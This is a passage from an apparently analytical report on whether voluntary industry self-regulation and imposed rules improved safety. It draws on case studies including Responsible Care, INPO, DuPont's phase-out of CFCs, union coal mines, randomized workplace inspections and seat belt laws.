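Volvo is a better example of a company acting without being forced. Its engineer Nils Bohlin, who had worked on aircraft ejection seats, designed a seat belt that crossed both the chest and the hips and that people could fasten with one hand. Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and let other car makers use the design for free. No law required either step. Diamond Match had given up its patent under pressure from reformers and the president, while Volvo seems to have had little to gain from a law. Volvo did benefit, though, as safety became a large part of its reputation.

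Most people did not wear the seat belts that manufacturers fitted, so the belts did not protect them. In Britain, manufacturers had been fitting belts to new cars for years, but only about 40 per cent of drivers and front passengers wore them in 1982. Parliament made wearing them compulsory from the end of January 1983, and use rose above 90 per cent almost at once. In the United States, about 14 per cent of drivers wore belts in 1984, the year New York passed the first state law. By 1987, when more than half the states had such laws, about 42 per cent did. The American laws were weaker because in most of those states police could not stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

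### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies were already unpopular. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports industry polling in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of them fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so one company's carelessness hurt careful companies too.

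The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. The American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1989. The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for pollution. For instance, a company had to have a programme of "ongoing reduction" in waste, but King and Lenox point out that using less office paper could count.

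Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association. By the time of the study, the association had not expelled any company for failing to follow the code. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by estimating the normal emissions for its size and branch of the industry, and subtracting that estimate from its actual emissions. A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than its peers, and a falling score meant it was improving faster than they were.

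Large companies and those with well-known names were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect if they had more reputation to lose. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying the programme had made things worse.

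The researchers did find that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and they suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did some good indirectly. Membership may also have helped companies defend themselves, since after an accident they could point to the code as proof that they had not been negligent.

This kind of study is difficult because companies chose whether to join. If the companies that joined were those that found it hardest to cut pollution, they would look bad even if the programme had helped them. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to deal with this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies joined as a whole, but each plant had its own pollution level, so they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question.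 For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might make it more worthwhile for Dow Chemical to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, although nothing had changed there.

Plants whose owners belonged to the programme emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have otherwise. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no clear average effect in most versions of the analysis, and increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size in a few. The method also assumes that what a company learned at its plants in one state did not help it reduce pollution in another. But neither paper found that the programme reduced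 pollution.

The programme seems to have done more to reduce accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership cut accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, they found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, perhaps 15 per cent. Companies may have used the parts of the code that saved them money, since an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own workers, while legal emissions mostly affect other people.

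The association later required members to have an outside auditor certify their management systems, which can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing waste but not that its waste has fallen. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King and Lenox's research had a direct role in improving the programme. Outside checks were among the changes they had hoped for. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either.

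### What the law made companies publish

The emissions data in these studies come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that Congress created in 1986, after Bhopal, by requiring manufacturers to report each plant's toxic releases every year. Workers and communities in several states had already been demanding to know which chemicals nearby plants were using. According to EPA's *What is the Toxics Release Inventory Program?*, Bhopal and a serious leak at a sister plant in West Virginia strengthened those demands, and environmental groups took them up.

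The law required reports from any plant that had at least ten full-time employees and handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical, but it did not require anyone to pollute less. More than 22,000 plants reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of chemicals in 1988, according to EPA's *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*. Newspapers and campaigners could use these reports to name the biggest polluters in each town.

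According to King and Lenox, toxicity-weighted emissions from the chemical industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The Toxics Release Inventory is a more plausible cause than Responsible Care, because it covered both members and non-members of Responsible Care, and both improved. How much of the fall it caused is hard to tell. Nearly every plant of any size had to report, so there is no good comparison group, and ordinary pollution limits were tightening over the same years. In oil refining, those limits seem to explain much of the improvement. Companies also reported their own figures, which were often estimates.

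Disclosure works best when someone nearby cares about the reported numbers. *Toxics Release Inventory* (Toffel, 2012) makes this point by comparing toxic chemicals with greenhouse gases. Toxic chemicals worry a plant's neighbours and customers, but it is less clear who would press an individual plant about its greenhouse gases.

### INPO and the gorilla in the closet

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but the accident threatened every company that ran a nuclear plant, because the public and the regulator now doubted all of them. By the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

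Roughly every two years, a team from INPO visits each plant for about two weeks. It includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators at work, look at maintenance and training, and interview people at every level. INPO then gives the plant a score. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives learn how all the plants have done, so an executive whose plant is badly run has to face peers who know about it. INPO does not publish the scores. The companies say this makes plant staff more open with inspectors, but the public has to trust the system without seeing the scores.

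The chief executives have financial reasons to care about each other's plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes close links between INPO and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own. A company has to belong to INPO to get this insurance, and a poor INPO score can raise its premiums. Federal law also makes all the operators contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers.

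If embarrassment and money are not enough, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the power to close a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives another example, in which INPO brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by passing damaging information to the commission.

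Most people who have studied INPO think it worked. A typical American reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year around 1980, and by the late 1990s they were rare. But the many new rules that the commission introduced after Three Mile Island may also have reduced shutdowns, as may the fact that companies lost a lot of money whenever a reactor stopped. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when nearly every company in an industry joins a programme at about the same time, its effect is difficult to measure. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care did not reduce pollution.

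INPO also missed an acid leak that went on for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did the commission. In 2002 workers found that the acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

### Which conditions mattered?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for the safety groups that AI companies have joined. They chose industries where cooperation between companies had helped make people safer, so we can learn more from their cases about how such schemes succeed than about why others fail. Responsible Care is a useful contrast.

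| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies | all American nuclear operators |
| Who assessed a company | the company itself | INPO staff and people from other plants |
| Who saw the result | the trade association | other chief executives and the insurer |
| Penalty for doing badly | none in practice | embarrassment, higher premiums, referral to the regulator |
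| Competition between members | strong | weak, since most had a local monopoly |

King and Lenox conclude that a programme like Responsible Care probably needs penalties, and informed outsiders to apply them. The certification studies suggest that outside checks do little good without penalties. The earlier cases mostly fit this pattern. American physicists could hardly publish on fission in 1940 if journal editors refused to print it, and a biologist who ignored the NIH guidelines could lose a grant. In spring 1939, by contrast, Szilard had no penalty to use against Joliot and could only send him another telegram.

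INPO had several advantages at once, so it is hard to know which ones it needed. Aviation suggests that weak competition is not essential, since airlines compete fiercely yet share a great deal of information about near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Pilots have a reason to use the system because the regulator could otherwise fine them or suspend their licences.

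## Why do companies offer safety concessions?

American pilots report their own mistakes partly because the regulator could otherwise punish them, but nobody could have forced Volvo to give away its seat belt design. The reason for a concession affects how long it is likely to last. A company that acts only to prevent a law may lose interest once the bill fails.

### Telling motives apart

In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon calls the sudden turn to voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious". One explanation Lyon considers is that pollution is often a sign of waste, so cutting it also cuts costs. Innes and Sam (2008) list less flattering reasons. A company may want to discourage environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or to encourage tighter standards that will cost its competitors more. It may hope to avoid lawsuits and boycotts, or to be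 inspected less often. Managers may also believe a measure is right, or worry that skilled staff will leave without it.

| Motive | What the company wants | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | To avoid doing harm | It accepts a cost it could foresee before anyone asks, and keeps the measure after attention moves on |
| Fear of law | To prevent a stricter rule | It acts as a bill advances and slackens when the bill fails |
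| Liability | To avoid paying damages | It deals first with the harms that courts make it pay for |
| Boycotts | To keep customers | Companies with well-known brands act before their suppliers do |
| Keeping staff | To prevent resignations and hire more easily | It acts after staff protest, especially if their skills are scarce |
| Advantage over rivals | To sell more, or to burden competitors | It lobbies to make the measure compulsory and already has the patents or equipment |

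A company's stated motives are weak evidence, because almost any company will claim to act out of conviction. An unflattering admission is stronger evidence, such as when the match makers told Congress that they had taken Diamond's licence because they feared legislation. Timing is of limited help, because a scandal tends to bring boycotts, lawsuits and bills all at once. Periods when one kind of pressure disappeared and the others remained are more useful.

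### The threat of regulation

Theorists have studied fear of law more than any other reason. Political scientists call the threat of regulation the "shadow of hierarchy", where hierarchy means the government's power to give orders. Many of them believe that industries regulate themselves properly only when companies find this threat credible.

Loke thinks this threat of regulation had an effect both at Asilomar and after the anthrax attacks of 2001. After the attacks, new American security laws raised the possibility of more regulation for biologists, which arguably prompted journals and makers of synthetic DNA to write their own rules. But Szilard's campaign for secrecy showed that the threat is not always necessary.

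A threat can also backfire. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes how this happened in European freight. The pallets common in Europe fit badly into standard international containers. In the mid-1990s, companies that moved freight between road and rail began working on containers that would fit the pallets better, and by May 1997 they had provisionally agreed on designs. In 2003 the European Commission tried to help by hinting that it might make a single standard compulsory or subsidise it. The industry took the hint seriously, and the agreement began to break down.

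Meyer argues that the threat exposed a technical process to political conflict. Presumably, companies that could have ignored a voluntary standard now had a reason to fight over its contents. Without a threat, however, companies are less likely to agree on a costly guardrail than on a common container, because the guardrail mostly benefits other people, while the container mostly benefits the freight industry itself.

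### How large a concession?

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a political campaign like a competitor entering a market. An established company can keep a competitor out by making entry unprofitable, for instance by building so much capacity that prices would collapse if the competitor entered. A company can deter campaigners by adopting part of what they want, which leaves them with less to gain from a campaign. If organising is expensive, a partial concession may be enough to prevent the campaign.

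The economists tested this theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, since a campaign should be easier to organise in a state with more members. Companies reduced their releases where membership increased.

This is good evidence that pressure matters, but weaker evidence about which kind. Members of conservation groups can also boycott products, sue companies and complain to the plant manager. A rise in membership may reflect a wider concern about pollution that managers share.

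This report's own model, which follows, is much simpler than theirs and uses made-up numbers. Suppose that campaigners value each unit of safety at *b*. A campaign costs them *k* and has a probability *p* of winning a law that requires *m* units. If the campaign fails, they keep whatever the company has already offered, *v*. Staying quiet is therefore worth *bv* to them, while campaigning is worth

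*pbm* + (1 − *p*)*bv* − *k*.

Campaigning is no better than staying quiet once the company's offer reaches

*v\** = *m* − *k*/(*pb*).

Suppose that each unit of safety costs the company the same amount, and that a fight costs it nothing else. If the company offers nothing and fights, it will have to provide *pm* units on average, so it prefers to offer *v\** if *v\** is less than *pm*. Offering less than *v\** would waste money, because the campaign would go ahead anyway.

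The table shows what happens if *b* is 1, *m* is 10 and *p* is 0.5, so that a fight produces 5 units on average.

| Cost of a campaign (*k*) | Offer needed to prevent it (*v\**) | What the company does | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None (the formula gives −2) | Offers nothing, and nobody campaigns | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | Offers 4, and nobody campaigns | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | Offers nothing and fights | 5 |

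When a campaign costs 3, the company offers 4 units entirely because of pressure, since it would offer nothing if campaigning cost 6. But 4 is less than half of the 10 units the law would have required, and slightly less than a fight would have produced on average.

The campaigners are still better off with the offer. Without it, they could have expected a net gain of 2 units from a campaign, which would bring 5 on average and cost them 3. The people whom the guardrail protects may prefer a campaign if they aren't the ones paying for it, because the offer gives them 4 units instead of an average of 5, although the 4 are certain.

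The model also suggests that a company might offer nothing for either of two opposite reasons. If a campaign costs the campaigners 5 or more, they are too weak to worry about. If it costs them less than 2.5, they are so strong that satisfying them would cost the company more than fighting. The company makes a concession only when the campaign's cost is between those figures.

In real fights, companies pay lawyers and lose customers. If those losses were equivalent to four units of safety, the company would rather offer eight units than fight the strongest campaigners, and people would be safer than after an average fight. But the offer would still provide less safety than the law would, because campaigning always takes resources and the company can take advantage of that.

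Sometimes companies do more than the government later asks. Loke notes that the US government's guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the standards that manufacturers had already written. A desire to prevent a law does not explain this very well, unless the companies expected one stricter than the guidance. Pressure from their large customers may explain it better.

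### DuPont's promise

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn and are hardly poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol cans. DuPont was the largest producer, with about half of American capacity and a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

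DuPont responded with a conditional promise. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes a DuPont advertisement in the New York Times of 30 June 1975, which said the company was prepared to stop making the compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. DuPont told Congress much the same. The promise had no deadline and did not define reputable evidence, so DuPont could decide when the condition had been met. About two weeks after the advertisement, according to the case study, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone depletion theory "a load of rubbish".

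Smith (1998), a critical study of DuPont's ethics, argues that in the meantime the promise gained the company some credibility and slowed the move towards a ban. DuPont was also asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results of research it was helping to fund.

### The aerosol boycott

Molina and Rowland had called for a boycott of aerosols such as hairspray and deodorant. SC Johnson was the first large manufacturer to give way, announcing on 17 June 1975 that it had stopped using CFCs. The company's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, says that it left the aerosol business in several countries where it had no alternative to CFCs, and stopped selling antiperspirant in Britain, where it led the market.

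SC Johnson may have acted out of conviction, since no law required the change and the losses were easy to foresee, but it also planned to advertise the change on its labels. The replacement gases, propane and isobutane, were so cheap that the company eventually saved millions of dollars, though it is unclear how much of that saving it expected in 1975.

Other brands followed. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that fluorocarbon releases from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of about two-fifths before the federal ban took effect. Shoppers probably caused much of the drop, but not all of it, since Oregon had passed its own ban by then and a dozen states had considered bills. The companies that sold to shoppers gave way first, while DuPont, which sold to manufacturers, kept fighting.

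The boycott and ban eliminated between a quarter and a third of DuPont's CFC business. They also left American producers with too much capacity, which kept prices flat for more than a decade. European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols, so DuPont learned that a rule that applied only in the United States would help its competitors.

### DuPont changes sides

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits on CFCs beyond aerosols. DuPont helped to organise an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The threat of regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent a few years earlier to between 2 and 4 per cent.

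DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes. Accounts differ on how much it had been spending. Smith gives $3 million to $4 million a year in the late 1970s, while Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) gives about $70 million for the second half of the decade.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. *There's Money in the Air* (James Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the most detailed account of what DuPont did next. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They found that growing production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. Steed and the Alliance's director also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

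That September DuPont came out in favour of international limits, though at first it wanted only to stop production from growing. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a compromise that required a 50 per cent cut by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). DuPont supported it as long as the terms did not give European companies an advantage.

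DuPont's case partly resembles the model, because the company accepted a limit to avoid a stricter one. But DuPont wanted a binding rule for every producer, since it would have lost sales to competitors if it had made cuts alone. The model has only one company, so it leaves out competition.

DuPont's concession in the strict sense came six months later, when it promised to do more than any law required. Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* gives the sequence of events. On 22 February 1988 three senators wrote to remind DuPont of its promise from the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March, repeating the promise but saying that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. In mid-March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned by up to 3 per cent over parts of the United States and Europe. On 24 March DuPont announced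 that it would stop making CFCs altogether, but it did not say when.

### Science, law or profit?

DuPont has always said that it based its 1988 decision to phase out CFCs on the science. In later testimony, the company called the decision voluntary and unilateral. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

The science almost certainly explains the date. McFarland had sat on the panel, and it is hard to see what else could have reversed the chairman's position in under three weeks. A fuller Los Angeles Times report mentions the senators' letter, which embarrassed the company, but DuPont had already refused the request in it.

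Even so, Maxwell and Briscoe think the important decision came in 1986, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up a change already under way. DuPont's managers knew in 1988 that the panel's findings would lead to faster regulation. A bill that went further than the treaty was already before Congress. A vice-president also argued that if DuPont did not announce first, another producer would, and DuPont would lose the credit.

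Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins, and they made up only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and money to make them. Some of DuPont's European competitors suspected it had already made a technical breakthrough.

There are two problems with treating profit as the main cause. First, the substitutes were not ready. In Grist's *No ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), the policy scholar Edward Parson calls the belief that they were ready a common mistake about the case. Preliminary work in the 1970s had found serious problems with every alternative, and the companies thought developing one would take ten years of research. By 1986 the industry admitted that five years would probably be enough.

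Second, DuPont's research spending does not suggest that it was about to seize a new market. Smith reports that its spending on substitutes research, as a share of sales, was less than half the company's average until 1988. According to Falkner, the large increase came after the treaty, to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. DuPont may have been waiting until it was sure of having customers, but in that case the profits depended on the law. As Heckert later wrote, the substitutes could not compete with CFCs because they cost more.

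INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school teaching case, asks why DuPont did not turn to innovation and work with governments in the early 1970s. Price is probably a large part of the answer, since nobody had much reason to buy an expensive substitute while CFCs were cheap and legal.

DuPont gave up its research in the early 1980s, just as the threat of regulation receded. The scientific estimates also became more reassuring in those years, so either less fear of regulation or less concern about the science could explain the decision. The evidence from 1986 is clearer. DuPont's staff expected a strict American law, and the company backed milder rules that would also bind its competitors. Fear of regulation best explains that change, although the ozone hole had made regulation likely again. Poor profits from CFCs made the change easier.

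The public's role is more disputed. Dialogue Earth rejects the usual account, in which public demand led to the treaty. That may be right for 1986 and 1987, when most of the pressure came from scientists, officials and environmental groups. It is less convincing for the 1970s, when shoppers abandoned aerosols before the government banned them. That made CFCs less profitable, so DuPont had less to lose ten years later.

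The new market was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies, which had been its most profitable CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Congress taxed the extra profits from the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

Twenty years after the advertisement, DuPont was still making some CFCs. It said that the US government had asked it to continue because people still needed them, and that stopping would not meaningfully affect its finances. Smith regards this as a failure to keep the promise. But DuPont had cut production for sale by 75 per cent since 1986 and had made less than the treaty allowed. By then the decision was no longer entirely DuPont's, because President George Bush had announced that American production would end by the end of 1995.

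## Did rules imposed from outside make people safer?

Whether a rule worked is a separate question from who brought it about. DuPont's reasons for giving up CFCs made no difference to the ozone layer, and strong public pressure produced a useless steamboat law in 1838. The best evidence on whether rules work comes from American workplaces, where employers have to report injuries and inspectors have sometimes visited sites chosen at random.

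### Union mines and unreported injuries

The United Mine Workers has safety committees at individual mines that carry out their own inspections, accompany federal inspectors and, under the union's main contract, can shut down a dangerous section. Despite these powers, studies of the 1970s mostly found that union mines reported at least as many injuries as other mines. Appleton and Baker, who compared 213 mines in Kentucky and Virginia in 1978, found more injuries at the union mines and suggested that union miners might be less motivated.

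*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) re-examined the question with data on 2,635 underground bituminous coal mines from 1993 to 2010. The main problem was reporting bias. A miner without a union may not report a bad back for fear of losing the job, while a union miner may report it, or occasionally exaggerate it. Union mines would then look more dangerous even if they were safer. Deaths are almost impossible to hide, and serious injuries such as a crushed hand are harder to hide than minor ones. So if reporting bias distorted the figures, union mines should look worst on minor injuries and best on deaths.

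The results fit this prediction. The table gives the main estimates, which adjust for hours worked, the mine's size, age and productivity, its past injuries and penalties, and several other differences.

| Type of injury | How easily it goes unreported | Union mines compared with non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as strains | Most easily | 35% more |
| All injuries | Fairly easily | 15% more |
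| Traumatic, such as fractures, burns and amputations | Less easily | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | Hardly ever | 65% fewer |

Allowing for chance, the reduction could be 14 to 32 per cent for traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent for deaths. The range for deaths is wide because the sample included only 353 of them.

This is an association, and unions may not have caused all of it. Morantz had no data on the age, experience or pay of the miners at each mine. Most researchers think that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would hide some of the benefit. But the owners who spend least on safety might also be the best at keeping unions out, which would exaggerate it. Comparing each mine before and after it gained or lost a union should remove many of these differences. Morantz did this for 164 mines and found about 60 per cent fewer deaths under a union but no clear effect on traumatic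 injuries. This comparison is also imperfect, because more than half of these mines went through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in production, around the time they gained or lost a union.

The earlier studies may have been partly right. Morantz applied a method like Appleton and Baker's to the newer data and still found union mines safer on serious injuries, so the old method alone does not explain the old results. The union's effect on traumatic injuries was also small and uncertain until 1998, then grew to about 30 per cent. One plausible explanation is that miners took a long time to learn to use the new legal rights they won in the 1969 Coal Act. There were 414 strikes at bituminous mines in 1978, and the union did not start training its safety committees seriously until the 1980s.

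Unions may also have made mines safer much earlier. Morantz reads Boal's *The Effect of Unionism on Accidents in U.S. Coal Mining, 1897-1929* (2009) as evidence that unions did no harm in that period and may have helped. In a later study of about 500 mines, *Work intensity and worker safety in early twentieth-century coal mining* (2018), Boal found more definitely that the union reduced deaths. Mine owners paid by the ton, and observers blamed accidents on miners who hurried. Boal estimates that working 10 per cent faster raised deaths by about 5 per cent, but the union had little effect on the pace of work, so it must have reduced deaths mainly in some other way.

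Outside mining the evidence is weaker. Donado followed the same people over time and found that about 40 per cent of the gap in reported injuries between union and non-union workers came from lasting differences between the workers. Even after further adjustments, unions did not seem to reduce non-fatal injuries. A better method is to compare workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. These workplaces should be much alike, so a later difference in safety is probably due to the union. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022) made this comparison in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* and found no detectable effect on average accident rates, though more workplaces had very low rates. A union that barely won a vote probably has less influence than the miners' union had after a century of organising, and many such unions never get a contract.

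### Inspections by lottery

Inspectors' effect on safety is hard to measure because they tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so inspectors may get credit for a drop that was already likely.

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than company logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries.

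In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, and that the benefit lasted at least five years. Inspected companies were no more likely to close, and the study found no significant effect on jobs, pay or sales. Inspections could still have cost companies money. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent.

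Levine called the study a randomised trial, but the Department of Labor reviewed the evidence and rated it only "moderate". The safety agency had chosen workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it had chosen from, so they had to find a comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, which makes a large error less likely.

The same three researchers later studied federal inspections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the 1970 Act, had randomly selected some of the most hazardous workplaces in the country for inspection, and the study covered 13,251 of them. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that funded the work, inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4 per cent over roughly four years,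 though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The study again found no significant effect on business.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger effect of 9 per cent over five years, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Inspections in the comparison group probably explain part of the difference. About a quarter of the workplaces that OSHA did not pick in a given year had an inspection within the next three years, which made the two groups more alike. The 4 per cent figure does not correct for this. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so inspections look like good value even at the lower estimate of 0.8 fewer serious injuries each.

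Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used a different method and also found a benefit. OSHA was much more likely to inspect workplaces whose past injury rates were just above a cutoff than those just below it. Comparing the two groups, Li and Singleton estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries per 100 full-time workers.

These studies measure the effect of one more inspection where the rules already exist. They don't count any precautions employers take because an inspector might come, so they may understate the effect of the whole system. They also provide little evidence on whether each rule is worth its cost.

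### Vinyl chloride and the forecasts of ruin

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the B. F. Goodrich company reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer so rare that several cases at one plant could hardly be a coincidence. The legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was then 500 parts per million. An Italian researcher, Cesare Maltoni, had already found the same cancer in rats that breathed 250 parts per million. American manufacturers knew of his finding by 1973 but had agreed to keep it confidential.

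OSHA set an emergency limit of 50 parts per million in April, but animals then developed cancer at that level too. Unions demanded that employers allow no detectable exposure, and OSHA proposed a similar rule in May. The plastics industry said compliance was impossible. Its consultants forecast that the rule could eliminate up to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion in production.

The final rule, issued in October 1974, set a limit of 1 part per million averaged over a working day. Manufacturers challenged it in court and lost, and it took effect in April 1975. Manufacturers sealed leaks, cleaned the reaction vessels with water jets instead of sending people inside to scrape them, and removed leftover gas from the finished plastic. Some of the recovered gas was worth money because it was their raw material. Goodrich developed a process for removing the gas and licensed it to competitors.

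The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reviewed the case in 1995. It cited an estimate that companies had spent $228 million to $278 million on compliance, about a quarter of the $1 billion that OSHA's consultants had expected. PVC production kept growing.

The comparison with $90 billion is a little unfair to the industry, because the figure assumed that plants and many of their customers would have to close. That assumption was wrong, but before 1975 nobody had run a full-sized plant at 1 part per million. A better lesson is that forecasts based on existing equipment leave out what engineers will invent once they have to. Engineers won't find a solution every time, and some plants did have trouble meeting the limit.

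The health benefit took decades to appear because the cancer develops slowly. Researchers have since found hardly any cases among workers who started after the limit took effect. Workers had demanded near-zero exposure, and in this case the stricter rule was probably worth having.

### Do safer cars make worse drivers?

A safety rule can fail if people respond to it by taking more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had happened after the car safety law of 1966, because drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to slow down. He used figures from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how road deaths depended on income, alcohol, speed, the number of young drivers and other influences. He then predicted how many people would have died after 1965 without the new standards. About as many people died as he had predicted.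 Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying, and there were more crashes.

The argument is reasonable, but the prediction depended on the details of Peltzman's equations. Other researchers made modest changes to them and found a large saving in lives. His method also combined old and new cars, although only the new ones had to meet the standards. Leon Robertson, a public health researcher, compared cars built before and after the standards that were on the road in the same years. People in the newer cars were less likely to die, and the newer cars did not kill more pedestrians.

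Seat belt laws are another test because they changed people's behaviour within a few months. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states, which adopted these laws at different times, and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant sign of more careless driving. After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, the statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin found large falls in deaths and serious injuries among drivers and front passengers, but more deaths than expected among rear passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

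Drivers may offset some of the safety benefit by driving less carefully, but the later evidence mostly contradicts the claim that they offset all of it. The effect should also depend on the device. Drivers can tell when brakes are better and may drive faster because of it. Few drivers think about a steering column that collapses in a crash, so it is unlikely to make them reckless.

### The man with the red flag

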